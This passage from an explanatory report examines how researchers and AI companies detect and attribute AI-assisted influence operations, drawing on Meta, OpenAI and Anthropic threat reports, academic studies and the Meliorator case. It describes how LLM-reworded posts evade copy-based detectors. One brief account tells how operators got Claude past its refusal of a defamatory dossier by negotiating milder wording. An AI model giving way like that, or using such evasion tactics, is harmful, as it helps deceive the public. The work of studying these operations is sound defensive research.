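Investigators can therefore use a cluster to decide where to look, but they usually also need evidence of false identities to show deception. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) uses both kinds of evidence. It describes a group of 68 accounts that posted identical content at the same times and used synthetic voices. Of these accounts, 21 had usernames consisting of "user" and a long number, and many of those 21 had empty biographies and inflated follower counts. Fans might also post in unison, but they have little reason to do so from many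 blank profiles.

### What rewording hides

Copied text used to be one of the easiest traces to find. A language model can now write a different version of the same message for every account, in several languages if necessary. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested how much this matters by inserting invented campaigns into their real Telegram data, so they knew which channels belonged to each campaign.

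Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 fake channels. A language model wrote their posts in the style of real channels. Most were ordinary comments on the news, with one or four campaign messages a day. In some campaigns all the channels posted the same text within five minutes, while in others they posted reworded or translated versions over six hours.

Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, dropped its links or spread out its posts. Another detector compared the meaning of posts. It used a model that turns each post into a list of numbers, with similar lists for posts that have similar meanings, even in different languages. It then compared the lists using cosine similarity. This detector found the louder campaigns, including those in both English and Russian, but missed the quiet ones. It also wrongly flagged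 some political viewpoints more often than others, so suspending channels on this evidence alone would treat some sides more harshly.

Wording can still be a clue. The researchers had the same model imitate 100 real channels, and a simple program that compared short strings of letters could usually tell the imitations from the channels' own posts. But the model dates from 2024, and newer ones may imitate better.

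Rewording a message doesn't change where it sends readers, whom it answers or when the account became active. Operators can vary these too, but doing so often makes the operation less effective. If the goal is to bring readers to a website, some of the posts have to send them there, and accounts meant to make another account look popular have to interact with it.

Many operators still reuse the same text across accounts. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) lists copied text templates and concentrated reposting among the simplest and most persistent tactics. One network in Meta's August 2026 report, run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, used language models to write unique articles for its websites, but one cluster of its accounts then posted identical messages in quick succession.

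### Chatbots that gave themselves away

In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer searched Twitter for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it declined a request. Many of the people who had posted it were quoting the chatbot. But the search also led to a group of accounts that promoted the same three websites. The researchers named this network fox8 after one of the sites. Their study, *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, identified 1,140 accounts, which they checked by hand.

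The fox8 accounts used stolen pictures, posted heavily about cryptocurrency, and replied to and reposted one another. Their links and interactions connected them, even though software for detecting AI-written text could not reliably distinguish them from human accounts. Some of their posts also contained phrases that revealed the use of a language model, and the same kind of slip exposed a small group among the 1,420 accounts with generated faces that Yang's team later collected. A simple filter can remove such phrases, so these cases probably represent the more careless operators. Yang and Menczer did not identify who ran fox8.

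In October 2024, *Digital Yard Signs*, by Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, described a network of at least 686 accounts on X that had posted more than 130,000 times since January 2024. The accounts supported Donald Trump and Republican candidates in several Senate races, mostly by replying to other people's posts. The operators seem to have started with OpenAI's models and then switched to Dolphin, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama modified to have fewer restrictions.

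The replies varied so much that a search for copied sentences would have found little, but the accounts kept returning to the same contests and taking the same side. A group of party volunteers could do the same, so the machine-written text and false identities were stronger evidence that the accounts were fake. The Clemson researchers could not tell from any of this who was responsible, or whether the operators were foreign or American.

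### Creators and amplifiers

Some networks have a visible division of labor. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (March 2026) describes an Iranian operation with 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two Pages. A few "creator" personas, including an American political scientist with a doctorate and an Albanian cartoonist, had detailed biographies and several AI-generated portraits each. A larger group of simpler "amplifier" accounts liked, shared and commented on the creators' posts.

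The arrangement makes a creator look popular, but it also leaves a pattern that links the accounts. Even if the amplifiers all write different comments, they keep commenting on posts by the same few creators. The creators also reposted and tagged well-known pro-Palestinian voices, probably hoping for a repost in return. An analyst who followed only these interactions could mistake real activists for members of the network.

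Meta's investigators started from suspected activity in the region and combined technical traces with shared behavior. The operators used proxy servers and devices with no history that could connect them to earlier accounts, but Meta still found signals, which it did not publish, linking the network to individuals in Iran. The operation began on X in 2024 and started targeting English speakers on Meta's services in the summer of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta removed it in the last quarter of 2025 and called it early-stage because it had not yet built a real audience. About 41,000 accounts followed at least one of its Instagram accounts, but Meta found negligible engagement from real communities.

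The operators soon tried to return with much less effort. Their new accounts mostly wrote comments, some about protests inside Iran, while others posed as Americans and stayed largely inactive. Amplifiers without creators have fewer visible connections, but such simple accounts are easier to recognize as fake. Meta's automated systems caught some of the new accounts, and its investigators removed the rest.

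An Israeli operation described in Meta's August report automated its amplifier accounts. It had 1,044 Instagram and 215 Facebook accounts, and clusters of them used an AI service to write comments suited to each post. The operators called the method "Mother-Child". Each comment could be new, but the "child" accounts still had to comment on their "mother" accounts' posts. Meta thinks the operation probably worked for several clients, so even a correct link between two of its campaigns would not show that the same client had ordered both.

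### A military network posing as Baloch journalists

A smaller Pakistani network used AI at almost every stage. It had 23 Facebook accounts, eight Pages and 14 Instagram accounts, and promoted Pakistan's central government to audiences in Pakistan. Its personas claimed to be journalists and activists from Balochistan, a province with a long-running separatist insurgency. The operators used AI tools to choose targets, write posts in English and Urdu, and generate video interviews with photorealistic "journalists". Many of the profile pictures, however, were stolen photographs of people in regional dress.

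The fake accounts used different faces and languages but all served one brand, a blog called "The Balochistan Diaries". They ran its Pages, bought its advertisements and promoted its posts. As in the case of The BL, this administrative control is stronger evidence that the personas belong together than their shared opinions are.

Meta began the investigation after another company shared information. It attributed the network to Inter-Services Public Relations, the media wing of Pakistan's military, but did not publicly explain how it reached that conclusion. The personas' shared work for the blog shows that they belonged together, but not that they belonged to the military, since a private supporter of the government could have run a similar blog.

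### PRISONBREAK and the bombing of Evin Prison

Timing can also connect personas. In October 2025 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a network it called PRISONBREAK, made up of more than 50 X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The accounts dated from 2023, but nearly all their activity began in January 2025. A real person may neglect an account for a year and a half, but dozens of like-minded people are unlikely to do so and then all return at about the same time.

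On June 23, 2025, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, which holds many political prisoners. While the attack was apparently still under way, the network posted an AI-generated video that supposedly showed an explosion at the prison's entrance. Some news outlets treated the video as real. Citizen Lab thought the timing suggested that the network had prepared beforehand. That inference is reasonable, but the video alone would not prove it, since a prepared operator with a video generator can react to the first reports within minutes.

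Citizen Lab compared several explanations and concluded that the evidence was most consistent with an unidentified Israeli government agency, or a contractor under its close supervision, running the operation. It did not give a probability. This caution was appropriate because the researchers worked from public activity and did not have X's login records. The accounts' shared history is good evidence that they belonged together. The case against Israel depends more on the timing of the posts and on who stood to benefit, which includes other opponents of the Iranian government.

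### Aged accounts and renamed Pages

A shared creation date may mean only that the accounts came from the same supplier, as with the YouTube accounts that Storm-1516 used. Such suppliers can be very large. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for sale once they had aged.

Behavior after the purchase can be more revealing. A Russian network that targeted Hungary's 2026 election used Pages that had posted ordinary news for months. Its operators renamed them all at the same time, just before the campaign began. Unrelated customers of the same dealer would have no reason to do that.

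### Doppelganger splits up

The Russian campaign Doppelganger shows what happens to these traces when an operation breaks into smaller ones. Meta first reported on it in 2022 and attributed it to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company. It became known for its many websites imitating real news outlets. By late 2024, its activity on Meta's services was mainly advertisements with pictures, a few words and no links. It made little effort to build personas, and Meta's systems usually blocked the advertisements before anyone saw them.

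In late January 2026 this activity stopped for more than a month. It resumed in March with the same methods but a new target, Hungary, ahead of its election. In late May it began targeting France and Germany again, but not Israel. Meanwhile, the organizations behind Doppelganger were running smaller campaigns with different methods.

One operation had only ten Facebook accounts, seven Pages and four Instagram accounts. It promoted supposed local news sites in the European Union and Ukraine. Its advertisements sent readers through a chain of redirects and showed different content depending on the reader's location. Doppelganger's advertisements had done the same in 2023 and 2024.

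ANO Dialog, an organization founded by Moscow's city government, ran other campaigns. One supported a Russian-Armenian billionaire and his party in Armenia's June 2026 election. It also addressed Armenians abroad through personas such as "Ani", a probably AI-generated 25-year-old who claimed to split her time between Berlin and Yerevan. The network's generated videos matched its personas' profile pictures, so comparing them would have revealed no inconsistency. Another campaign, run with a Russian public relations firm, published slanted opinion polls under the name of an invented research institute in Moldova.

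These campaigns have different targets, personas and formats, so a search for accounts that behave alike would probably not group them. Meta connected ANO Dialog's work with Doppelganger partly because both used similar redirects and had hired the same contractor. The redirects are weak evidence by themselves, since other operators can copy a technique Meta has publicly described. A shared contractor is harder to explain as imitation, although a contractor may work for several unrelated clients.

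## What can the companies that supply the AI see?

When an operator asks a chatbot for fifty versions of the same comment, the company that runs the chatbot can see the repetition even if readers can't. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in Kenya in which one person used the company's model, Claude, to produce political posts in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous comments. Many of the posts praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The person also used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands, which suggests a marketer with several clients.

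### What the records contain

Operators often write prompts in their own language even when they want the result in another. The promoters of the International Burke Institute wrote in Russian, mostly to get comments in English. The language of a prompt is a useful but rough clue to where an operator is. Many Israelis speak Russian, and the institute claimed to be in Israel, so the language alone could not show whether the promoters were in Moscow or Tel Aviv.

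Login addresses might show where operators are, but operators usually hide them. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, and Anthropic blocks it from Iran, so people there connect through a VPN, a service that routes their traffic through another country. Students and programmers in those countries need one too, so using a VPN is weak evidence of bad intent. In the Burke case, OpenAI concluded that the accounts "very likely originated in Russia" but gave no evidence beyond language and VPN use.

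A user's instructions to a chatbot can be better evidence of intent than the text they publish. Many people ask a chatbot to correct their English, but few ask it to hide their nationality from readers, as the Burke operators did. Anthropic quotes a user in Bangladesh who had Claude invent Bengali news stories and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". A reader who saw only the stories could show that they were false, but not that the user knew it.

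A supplier can also learn from how an operator responds to a refusal. People building an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia asked Claude for a dossier on an opposition politician. After Claude identified the document as political defamation, they negotiated milder wording and carried on. Anyone who later found the dossier would see only the milder wording.

A company can also search the internet for text its model has written. Suppose its records show that one user received twelve comments about Austrian aid to Ukraine at 9:14, and that Lena Hofbauer, the invented nurse from Graz, and eleven other accounts posted them word for word between 9:20 and 9:40. Even if the comments have no phrase in common, the matches link all twelve accounts to one user. The order matters because a user may paste in a comment that is already online to have it translated. Longer matches are stronger evidence,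 since strangers often write "Enough is enough" independently but almost never the same forty words. An exact search will miss drafts that the operator rewrites by hand.

Some operators use chatbots to write or edit reports to their superiors. These reports can describe parts of an operation that didn't involve the chatbot.

### The Burke Institute

OpenAI's Burke investigation began with AI-generated posts on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Some were on accounts with the institute's name and logo. Others were on accounts presented as ordinary users, which did little except share the institute's articles.

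One operator also wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck), which criticized Ukraine, the EU and the German government. A second operator made logos for that channel and eleven others, aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of the channels' activity. Someone writing for German readers would have little use for a Russian summary, so the summaries were probably for a colleague or superior who does not read German.

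OpenAI's models had not generated the articles on the institute's website, so the site was harder to investigate from the company's own records. Investigators instead searched for earlier copies, as any outsider could, and found that 34 of 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts came from elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI does not say how it chose the 36, so the share for the whole site could be different. But readers can check its examples without trusting its account of the prompts.

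One of these was an article on migration from the Migration Policy Institute, an American think tank. The Burke site attributed it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry, and showed her photograph. One of the article's actual authors is Kate Hooper, so a person or program may have confused the two.

Journalists and the people named on the site could check other claims. One listed author learned the site was using her name only when a reporter contacted her, according to Fortune (2026), and others had died before the institute existed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the site also listed the council's own experts without their consent. The institute rejected the suggestion that it was not a legitimate think tank.

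### What a translation error can show

The phrase "the Svetofor coalition" appeared in one of the website's articles, not in a post from ChatGPT. Such errors occur when a person or program transliterates a term without recognizing what it refers to. This error suggests that the original text was in a Slavic language, but it is weak evidence of a covert operation because an honest scholar who writes in Russian might use the same bad translation software.

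The operators' Telegram channel "American Observer" had a similar problem. Its profile promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy", a phrase no American outlet would write. One operator had used ChatGPT to make the channel's picture, but OpenAI does not say where the phrase came from.

Language models make such errors less common in the finished text. Peace Data's operators had hired native writers to avoid them. The Burke operators could ask ChatGPT instead, but doing so left their Russian instructions in OpenAI's records. As models improve, the evidence of an operator's language moves from public posts to records that only the provider can see.

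Those records could not show how the institute's apparent representatives in Israel were connected to the Russian operators. The representatives might have been partners, paid contractors or people the operators had deceived. If they never used the banned ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI would have no prompts from them.

### Dark Clark and its reports to the boss

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described a Russian case in which the operators' own reports exposed them. They mainly used ChatGPT to write these reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that the operators were using AI as a shortcut, "but in this case it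 helped get them caught".

OpenAI named the operation "Dark Clark" after "Mia Clark", the fake persona through which the operators apparently controlled their Social Research Center in Latin America. The center presented itself as a platform for studying the region's Indian diaspora. Antoniuk reports that much of its published work seems to have been original research by unwitting local employees, so a detector of AI-written text would have had little to find there. The internal reports exposed the deception, which was about who gave the employees their instructions.

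The reports also described a hoax in Peru. The operators wrote that in May 2026 they had used a fake email address to pose as a regional education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera, who led a nationalist movement before and during the Second World War, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. A Polish news story about it then prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban for Bandera's supporters, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

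News coverage makes the operators' story more credible because the event evidently happened, but it doesn't prove that they caused it. OpenAI found that they had also taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, and warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". A school that still had the fake email could confirm the operators' role. Even without that confirmation, a plan in the chat records from before an event is much stronger evidence than a boast written after the news coverage.

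OpenAI rated the operation Category Five on the Breakout Scale, the first time it had given that rating. If the rating depends mainly on this one politician's response, it also depends on whether the operators started the affair.

### Seven journalists and a hundred articles

The Iranian operation described in the same publication, "Bogus Bylines", used AI for the articles themselves. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles in their names and draft emails to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published under these names in about a dozen outlets from July 2025 to October 2026. Most were about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The operators wrote their prompts mainly in Persian and connected through VPNs.

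Once the names were public, reporters could investigate the personas without seeing a prompt. Langmoen, in *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*, examined one of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", for the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, describes a column about the war that Hoskins, supposedly a freelance writer, had placed in a small Florida newspaper. He had also posted on the American site Daily Kos, but in a community section where anyone with an account can publish without prior staff review, so this is weaker evidence than the column that the operation could deceive editors. Middle East Monitor, a London-based site, had published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to NBC News figures cited by NPR.

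One of the names, "Michael Harrison", had already attracted attention in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). Such a common name would prove very little on its own, but a matching photograph, biography or email address would make the connection much stronger.

OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a firm running campaigns for hire, but could not identify the firm. It rated the articles Category Four and the operation's social media comments Category Two. The comments drew few likes or replies, while one of the outlets that published the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers.

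### When the evidence leads to a country but not an organization

The clearest evidence of an official connection in OpenAI's Chinese cases came from a user's own reports. In February 2026, OpenAI described how this user, who was connected to Chinese law enforcement, had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations". The user also documented a plan to fake a dissident's death with a false obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Rumors of the dissident's death later spread on Chinese-language platforms and matched details in the chats, according to NTD's *A CCP Official Turned to ChatGPT for Help*. NTD is a sister outlet of The Epoch Times and strongly opposes the Chinese government, but here it was relaying OpenAI's findings. The match shows that at least one of the user's plans corresponded to real events, but it doesn't confirm the size of the program the reports described.

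OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) says that two groups of accounts it described in June 2026 likely originated in China. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) says that users in the first group wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts written as if by Americans from various backgrounds. The posts criticized data centers in the United States. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that the users requested code to automate logins on several platforms and discussed in work reports how to avoid exposure. OpenAI linked this group to a particular entity, likely a private Chinese technology company.

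OpenAI could trace the second group, "Tech and Tariffs", to China but no further. These users asked for short comments and cartoons against American tariffs and technology policy. One cartoon showed Donald Trump sawing a ladder while standing on it. The users asked that China's leader, Xi Jinping, not appear in any of the cartoons, according to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked bots used ChatGPT to attack US data centers*. A government contractor might make that request, but so might anyone in China who fears being punished for mocking Xi.

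An X account in the second group had also posted pictures of the Philippine president that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had shared. OpenAI did not consider this enough to connect the two operations. That seems right, since anyone can copy a picture from a public account. A connection in OpenAI's private records, such as one user asking for pictures for both operations, would have been much stronger evidence.

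### Nine operations in Anthropic's records

Anthropic's September 2026 publication covers nine influence operations. They show a wide range of evidence and an equally wide range of results.

| Operation | Evidence that Anthropic describes | How far the attribution went |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio and news in the Central African Republic | Staff contracts, scripts and a tip from the research project All Eyes On Wagner | A local coordinator for Politology, a Russian influence organization |
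| About 70 fake news sites for audiences on six continents | Shared hosting; domain registrations from France within ten weeks | LKM Company, a French advertising agency; clients unknown |
| Election-manipulation platform for Malaysia | The operators' sales material, code and dashboards | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul |
| Articles and broadcasts for Russian state media | Drafts that matched published items | Individuals supplying Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT |
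| Iranian "cognitive warfare" plans | Users named their employers; branded documents; account data | Three Iranian state propaganda institutions |
| Invented news in Bengali | A program named "fake_news_3.py"; one person using 29 accounts | One person in Bangladesh; no proof of involvement by the party the stories favored |
| Campaign for the Iranian opposition group MEK | The same instructions in every workspace; mentions of a contract and the group's leaders | At least four employees of the group's media outlets; central control likely but unconfirmed |
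| Political posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI; batches of 50 posts | No name; possibly aligned with the ruling coalition |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | A standing instruction file naming senior officials as recipients | Officials of the United Arab Emirates, with high confidence |

The Iranian users took care to register with foreign phone numbers, but then repeatedly told Claude where they were and whom they worked for. People do this because describing the task gets better answers from a chatbot. Such claims are not proof, since users also invent jobs to get around a refusal, so Anthropic checked the people's roles in public sources. It also found the institutions' branding in document footers, which a user has less reason to fake in a private draft.

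In the case of the 70 news sites, private and public evidence supported each other. The supposedly independent newsrooms shared one hosting setup, which was connected to a single Claude account. On September 11, 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Outsiders could have noticed that timing and might have found the shared hosting, but they could not have traced the hosting to the Claude account. The agency wrote for opposing political sides, apparently depending on who was paying. Anthropic saw signs that customers with a stake in the Congo conflict were involved, but could not confirm who they were.

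The case against the United Arab Emirates depends heavily on documents written for the operation. A file that the user loaded into hundreds of sessions set out a plan to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood and named senior officials as its intended readers. Someone hoping to sell services to those officials might also write such a file. But Anthropic found that the user also funded the network of about 300 social media accounts that spread the material, so the file is less likely to be an unsolicited sales pitch. Anthropic did not publish the file or payment records, so readers cannot judge how well this evidence supports "high confidence".

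Politology, the organization in the Central African case, also appears in the Dark Clark case. OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to a specific group, but saw evidence of connections to Politology, which is reportedly a successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Internet Research Agency. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, notes that Russia's foreign intelligence service has reportedly taken over this network. Two AI companies thus came across the same name on two continents within weeks. Researchers had already written about Politology, however, and both companies may have relied on the same earlier work. The match would be strong corroboration only if each company had identified Politology from its own records.

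### What the companies cannot see

Some operators divide their work among several companies' models. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reports that this Russian operation, which returned after OpenAI had exposed it in 2024, made videos with other companies' tools. The Bangladeshi user asked Claude for at least 1,500 image descriptions. Claude could not generate the images itself, and Anthropic assumes that the user took the descriptions to another company's image generator. That company would have seen the image requests without the news stories that explained them.

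Companies can partly overcome this by exchanging information. Anthropic found the Kenyan user because OpenAI told it about someone who had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that Anthropic's published findings allowed OpenAI to connect a case to an operation it already knew as "A2Z". But when an operator runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the companies have no record of the prompts to share.

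Skilled operators may avoid the large American companies. Linvill doubted that China would use OpenAI's models if it were serious about influencing the American debate on data centers, according to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*. The Dark Clark and Emirati cases are some evidence against this, since both seem to have been serious efforts. Their operators apparently used the American companies' models because they were convenient.

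The operators' own figures are also weak evidence. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of likes and views for one senior official's account. But the platform also let users choose how many artificial views an account should receive, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister. Even if the dashboard counted correctly, it may have mostly counted fake engagement that the operators generated. Anthropic could not verify the numbers and rated the operation Category Two.

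Outsiders cannot inspect the logs at all. They can visit a fake news site, compare a copied article with the original or look for a post that a company has quoted, but they have to trust the company about the language of a prompt or the absence of evidence against a sponsor. AI companies also have an interest in how these cases look. A report of a disrupted operation makes the company look vigilant, and a low Breakout rating suggests that its product did little harm. This interest is a reason to have someone else check the findings, though not to assume that they are wrong.

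### The case for routine reports

AI companies decide for themselves when to publish and what to include. OpenAI published its first collection of cases, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, in May 2024 and had exposed 30 operations by October 2026. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, then none for the next ten months. Both companies use the Breakout Scale, which makes their judgments of reach easier to compare, but they have no common format for the rest. The evidence published with a case ranges from a list of websites and accounts to a few screenshots. Companies sometimes state how confident they are, but sometimes only mention "links".

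Soon after OpenAI's first collection appeared, Goldstein called for transparency and data sharing, arguing that influence operations work across the internet and defenders must too. Later cases support him. The return of "Michael Harrison" could be seen only because someone had published the name. All Eyes On Wagner's published research and tip led Anthropic to the Central African operation and independently confirmed who was involved.

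If a company publishes nothing for a year, outsiders can't tell whether it found no operations, did not look or chose not to say. Reporting on a fixed schedule and explaining how it had searched, even when it found nothing, would remove much of that doubt.

A standard format could require the same facts for every case: how investigators first noticed the accounts, how many they banned, what the users asked for, and how many outputs appeared in public. It could also separate evidence that outsiders can check from evidence only the company has, and state the likelihood of each attribution separately from the confidence in it, as American intelligence analysts must. For the Burke Institute, the copied articles would go in the first group and the Russian prompts in the second.

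Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Operators who learn which habit exposed them can change it, and chat records may contain private information about people the operators targeted, including dissidents. But these reasons apply mainly to full records, not to counts and categories. Companies could share the more sensitive details with vetted researchers under confidentiality rules.

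With standard reports, readers would still have to rely on the company's description of its own logs. To check that description, an outside auditor would need the right to read a sample of the original conversations, including some from cases the company had investigated and decided not to publish.

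## What evidence has been enough to name the operator?

Outside researchers seldom name an operator from their own evidence alone. *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) reviewed 59 reports by 24 organizations. Of these, 19 made their own attribution, 26 cited someone else's, 10 added evidence to someone else's, and 4 named nobody. Many of the secondhand attributions came from Facebook or Twitter, which gave favored research groups advance notice of a takedown but not the technical records behind it. Reports that only repeat a platform's conclusion therefore don't independently confirm it.

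### Kinds of evidence and who can get them

Pamment and Smith sort evidence by what it consists of and who can obtain it. Technical evidence is the digital and financial traces an operation leaves. Behavioral evidence covers how accounts act and interact, and contextual evidence covers what they post, the political setting and the likely motive.

| Evidence | Open sources | A company's private records | Classified sources |
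|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Domain ownership, IP addresses, business ties | Data from the platform's own systems | Intercepted signals; company records obtained by warrant |
| Behavioral | Posting, sharing and following | The same, with closed groups and private accounts | The same, with intercepts and informants |
| Contextual | Content, language, politics, who benefits | The same, with suspected links to earlier takedowns | The same, with secret political assessments |

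Technical evidence is usually the most useful for naming someone, because a payment or a login can lead to a particular person. Contextual evidence, such as who benefits from a campaign, is the easiest to obtain but the hardest to interpret. Several parties often stand to benefit, and Pamment and Smith warn that an operator can design a campaign to look like someone else's work.

The framework also includes a legal and ethical assessment, which mostly affects what investigators publish. In April 2020 the EU's diplomatic service reportedly softened a publication about Covid-19 disinformation after pressure from the Chinese government, though the publication only summarized existing research.

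Governments often have the best evidence, but also the strongest reasons to keep it secret. In one of Pamment and Smith's model cases, an intelligence agency has access to the computers of an organization that is interfering in an election. The agency can attribute the activity with high confidence, but it would lose its access if it published the proof. A French official described a similar problem to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, after raising cyberattacks from Russia on French government bodies with his Russian counterpart, Nikolai Patrushev. He said that accused states usually answer "prove it", and that the proof would show them how to avoid detection next time.

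### How much is enough?

Four years later, in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026) tested the framework on campaigns about Ukraine. They concluded that a robust attribution needs independent evidence from at least two of the three categories, along with a statement of what is missing.

The main example is a campaign from the second half of 2023 that portrayed Ukraine's leaders as corrupt. The technical evidence included linked Telegram channels, and a commercial monitoring tool identified 462 Russian-affiliated sources and 223 bots that repeated the claims. Accounts posed as Ukrainian media and posted almost simultaneously, and a group called the Digital Army of Russia issued instructions to participants. The messages matched those of Russian state media and peaked after events such as President Zelensky's visit to the United States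 that December. The investigators found no payments or contracts, but they concluded with high confidence (80 percent or more) that the campaign was "state-shaped to state-coordinated" by Russia.

These terms come from Jason Healey's ten-step scale of state responsibility for cyberattacks. The table shows the steps that matter most here.

| Step | The state's role | Evidence that would support it |
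|---|---|---|
| Encouraged | Encourages third parties as a matter of policy | Officials repeat the campaign's messages |
| Shaped | Gives third parties some support | Informal contact with officials; messages that change when the state's do |
| Coordinated | Coordinates third parties, often secretly | Contracts, shared information or technical help |
| Ordered | Has proxies run the campaign on its behalf | Proof of direct command |
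| Executed or integrated | Directly controls the campaign, using its own staff and resources | Proof of official direction |

The scale is more precise than "linked to Russia", but the evidence in this example fits "shaped" better than "coordinated". Smith and colleagues say that much of the evidence for coordination would be in private records, which they did not have. The instructions show that someone organized the participants, but to establish coordination, an investigator would also have to show that the Digital Army of Russia was working with the state. The 80 percent figure also mixes likelihood with confidence, which American intelligence rules keep separate.

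### Naming the operation first

European governments often name an operation before they can name its operator. France's VIGINUM groups incidents into a *mode opératoire informationnel*, such as Storm-1516. The Académie de Grenoble, a French education authority, quotes the definition as a set of behaviors, tools, techniques and resources that an actor or group uses. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, uses the English term "information manipulation set" for the same idea. EEAS (2026) cautions that the set is not the threat actor, who may remain unknown.

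This lets investigators connect new incidents to old ones without guessing at a sponsor. Of the 540 incidents the service recorded in 2025, it attributed 29 percent to Russia and 6 percent to China, and left 65 percent unattributed. It says the unattributed incidents show signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese assets. It also classified 86 percent of the roughly 3,000 channels that appeared most often as "state-aligned", a category it does not attribute to anyone. The label could easily mislead readers into assuming state control, because it would also fit a sincere supporter of the Kremlin.

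In March 2026, VIGINUM detected a new set of websites and accounts around France's municipal elections and named it Rokh Solis. Four websites shared technical features, and accounts that appeared inauthentic promoted them on TikTok, Instagram, X and Facebook, according to the Social Science Research Council's *VIGINUM Technical Report*. IRIS (2026), a French research institute, lists evidence that the actor was in Israel. Some of the sites had Hebrew characters in their metadata, some of the accounts were located in Israel, and some accounts shared posts associated with ELNET, a pro-Israel organization. VIGINUM also describes links to an Israeli angel investor.

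An impostor could easily add the Hebrew characters, and any supporter of Israel might share ELNET's posts. These clues, together with the locations and the investor, make an Israeli operator plausible but do not identify a client. French authorities suspected the Israeli firm BlackCore. L'Orient Today's *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes* quotes the French conclusion that investigators could not identify "the sponsor or sponsors, if indeed they exist". France asked Israel for explanations and help finding out who was responsible. The Israeli embassy in Paris replied that it was waiting for details from the French investigation so that Israel could conduct its own.

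VIGINUM could still classify the campaign as foreign digital interference, because the French definition requires a foreign actor but not necessarily a foreign state. Blaming a government is a separate step, which may follow VIGINUM's analysis of the operation, according to a more recent hearing at the Assemblée nationale. France used to avoid blaming Moscow even when the evidence clearly pointed there, according to *Dénoncer publiquement la Russie* (Jalabert, Van Puyvelde and Maguire, 2025). In May 2025 President Macron announced that France would systematically attribute hostile acts. Public attributions may therefore become more common in France even if the evidence does not improve.

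### Meliorator and its "souls"

American investigators had much more evidence in the case of Meliorator, a program for running fake accounts on X. On July 9, 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts. The FBI and partner agencies in the United States, Canada and the Netherlands published a technical advisory about the software on the same day.

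Operators controlled Meliorator through a panel called Brigadir. One tab contained "souls", the invented personas, and another contained "thoughts", the actions the software would carry out for them. An operator could choose features such as a persona's location and political views, and the software filled in whatever the operator left blank. It could also send each persona's traffic through a proxy server that matched its claimed location. One persona, posing as an American voter, replied to a federal candidate's posts about Ukraine with a video of President Putin justifying the war.

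The email addresses were the weak point. Every X account needed one, so the operators registered the domains mlrtr.com and otanmail.com with an American provider and ran their own mail servers. They could then create as many addresses as they liked, and the software could collect X's confirmation codes automatically. But a private mail domain also links the accounts that use it to each other and to the few people who control it, whereas an account with a Gmail address shares its domain with more than a billion others. The name "mlrtr" is "Meliorator" without its vowels.

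According to the Justice Department, a deputy editor-in-chief at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, organized the software's development. Since at least 2022, RT's leaders had been looking for ways to distribute information beyond ordinary television. In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, set up a private intelligence organization with the Kremlin's approval and money. Its members included the RT editor and other RT employees, and it used the accounts to spread disinformation. The department named the institutions but called the editor and the officer only "Individual A" and "FSB Officer 1".

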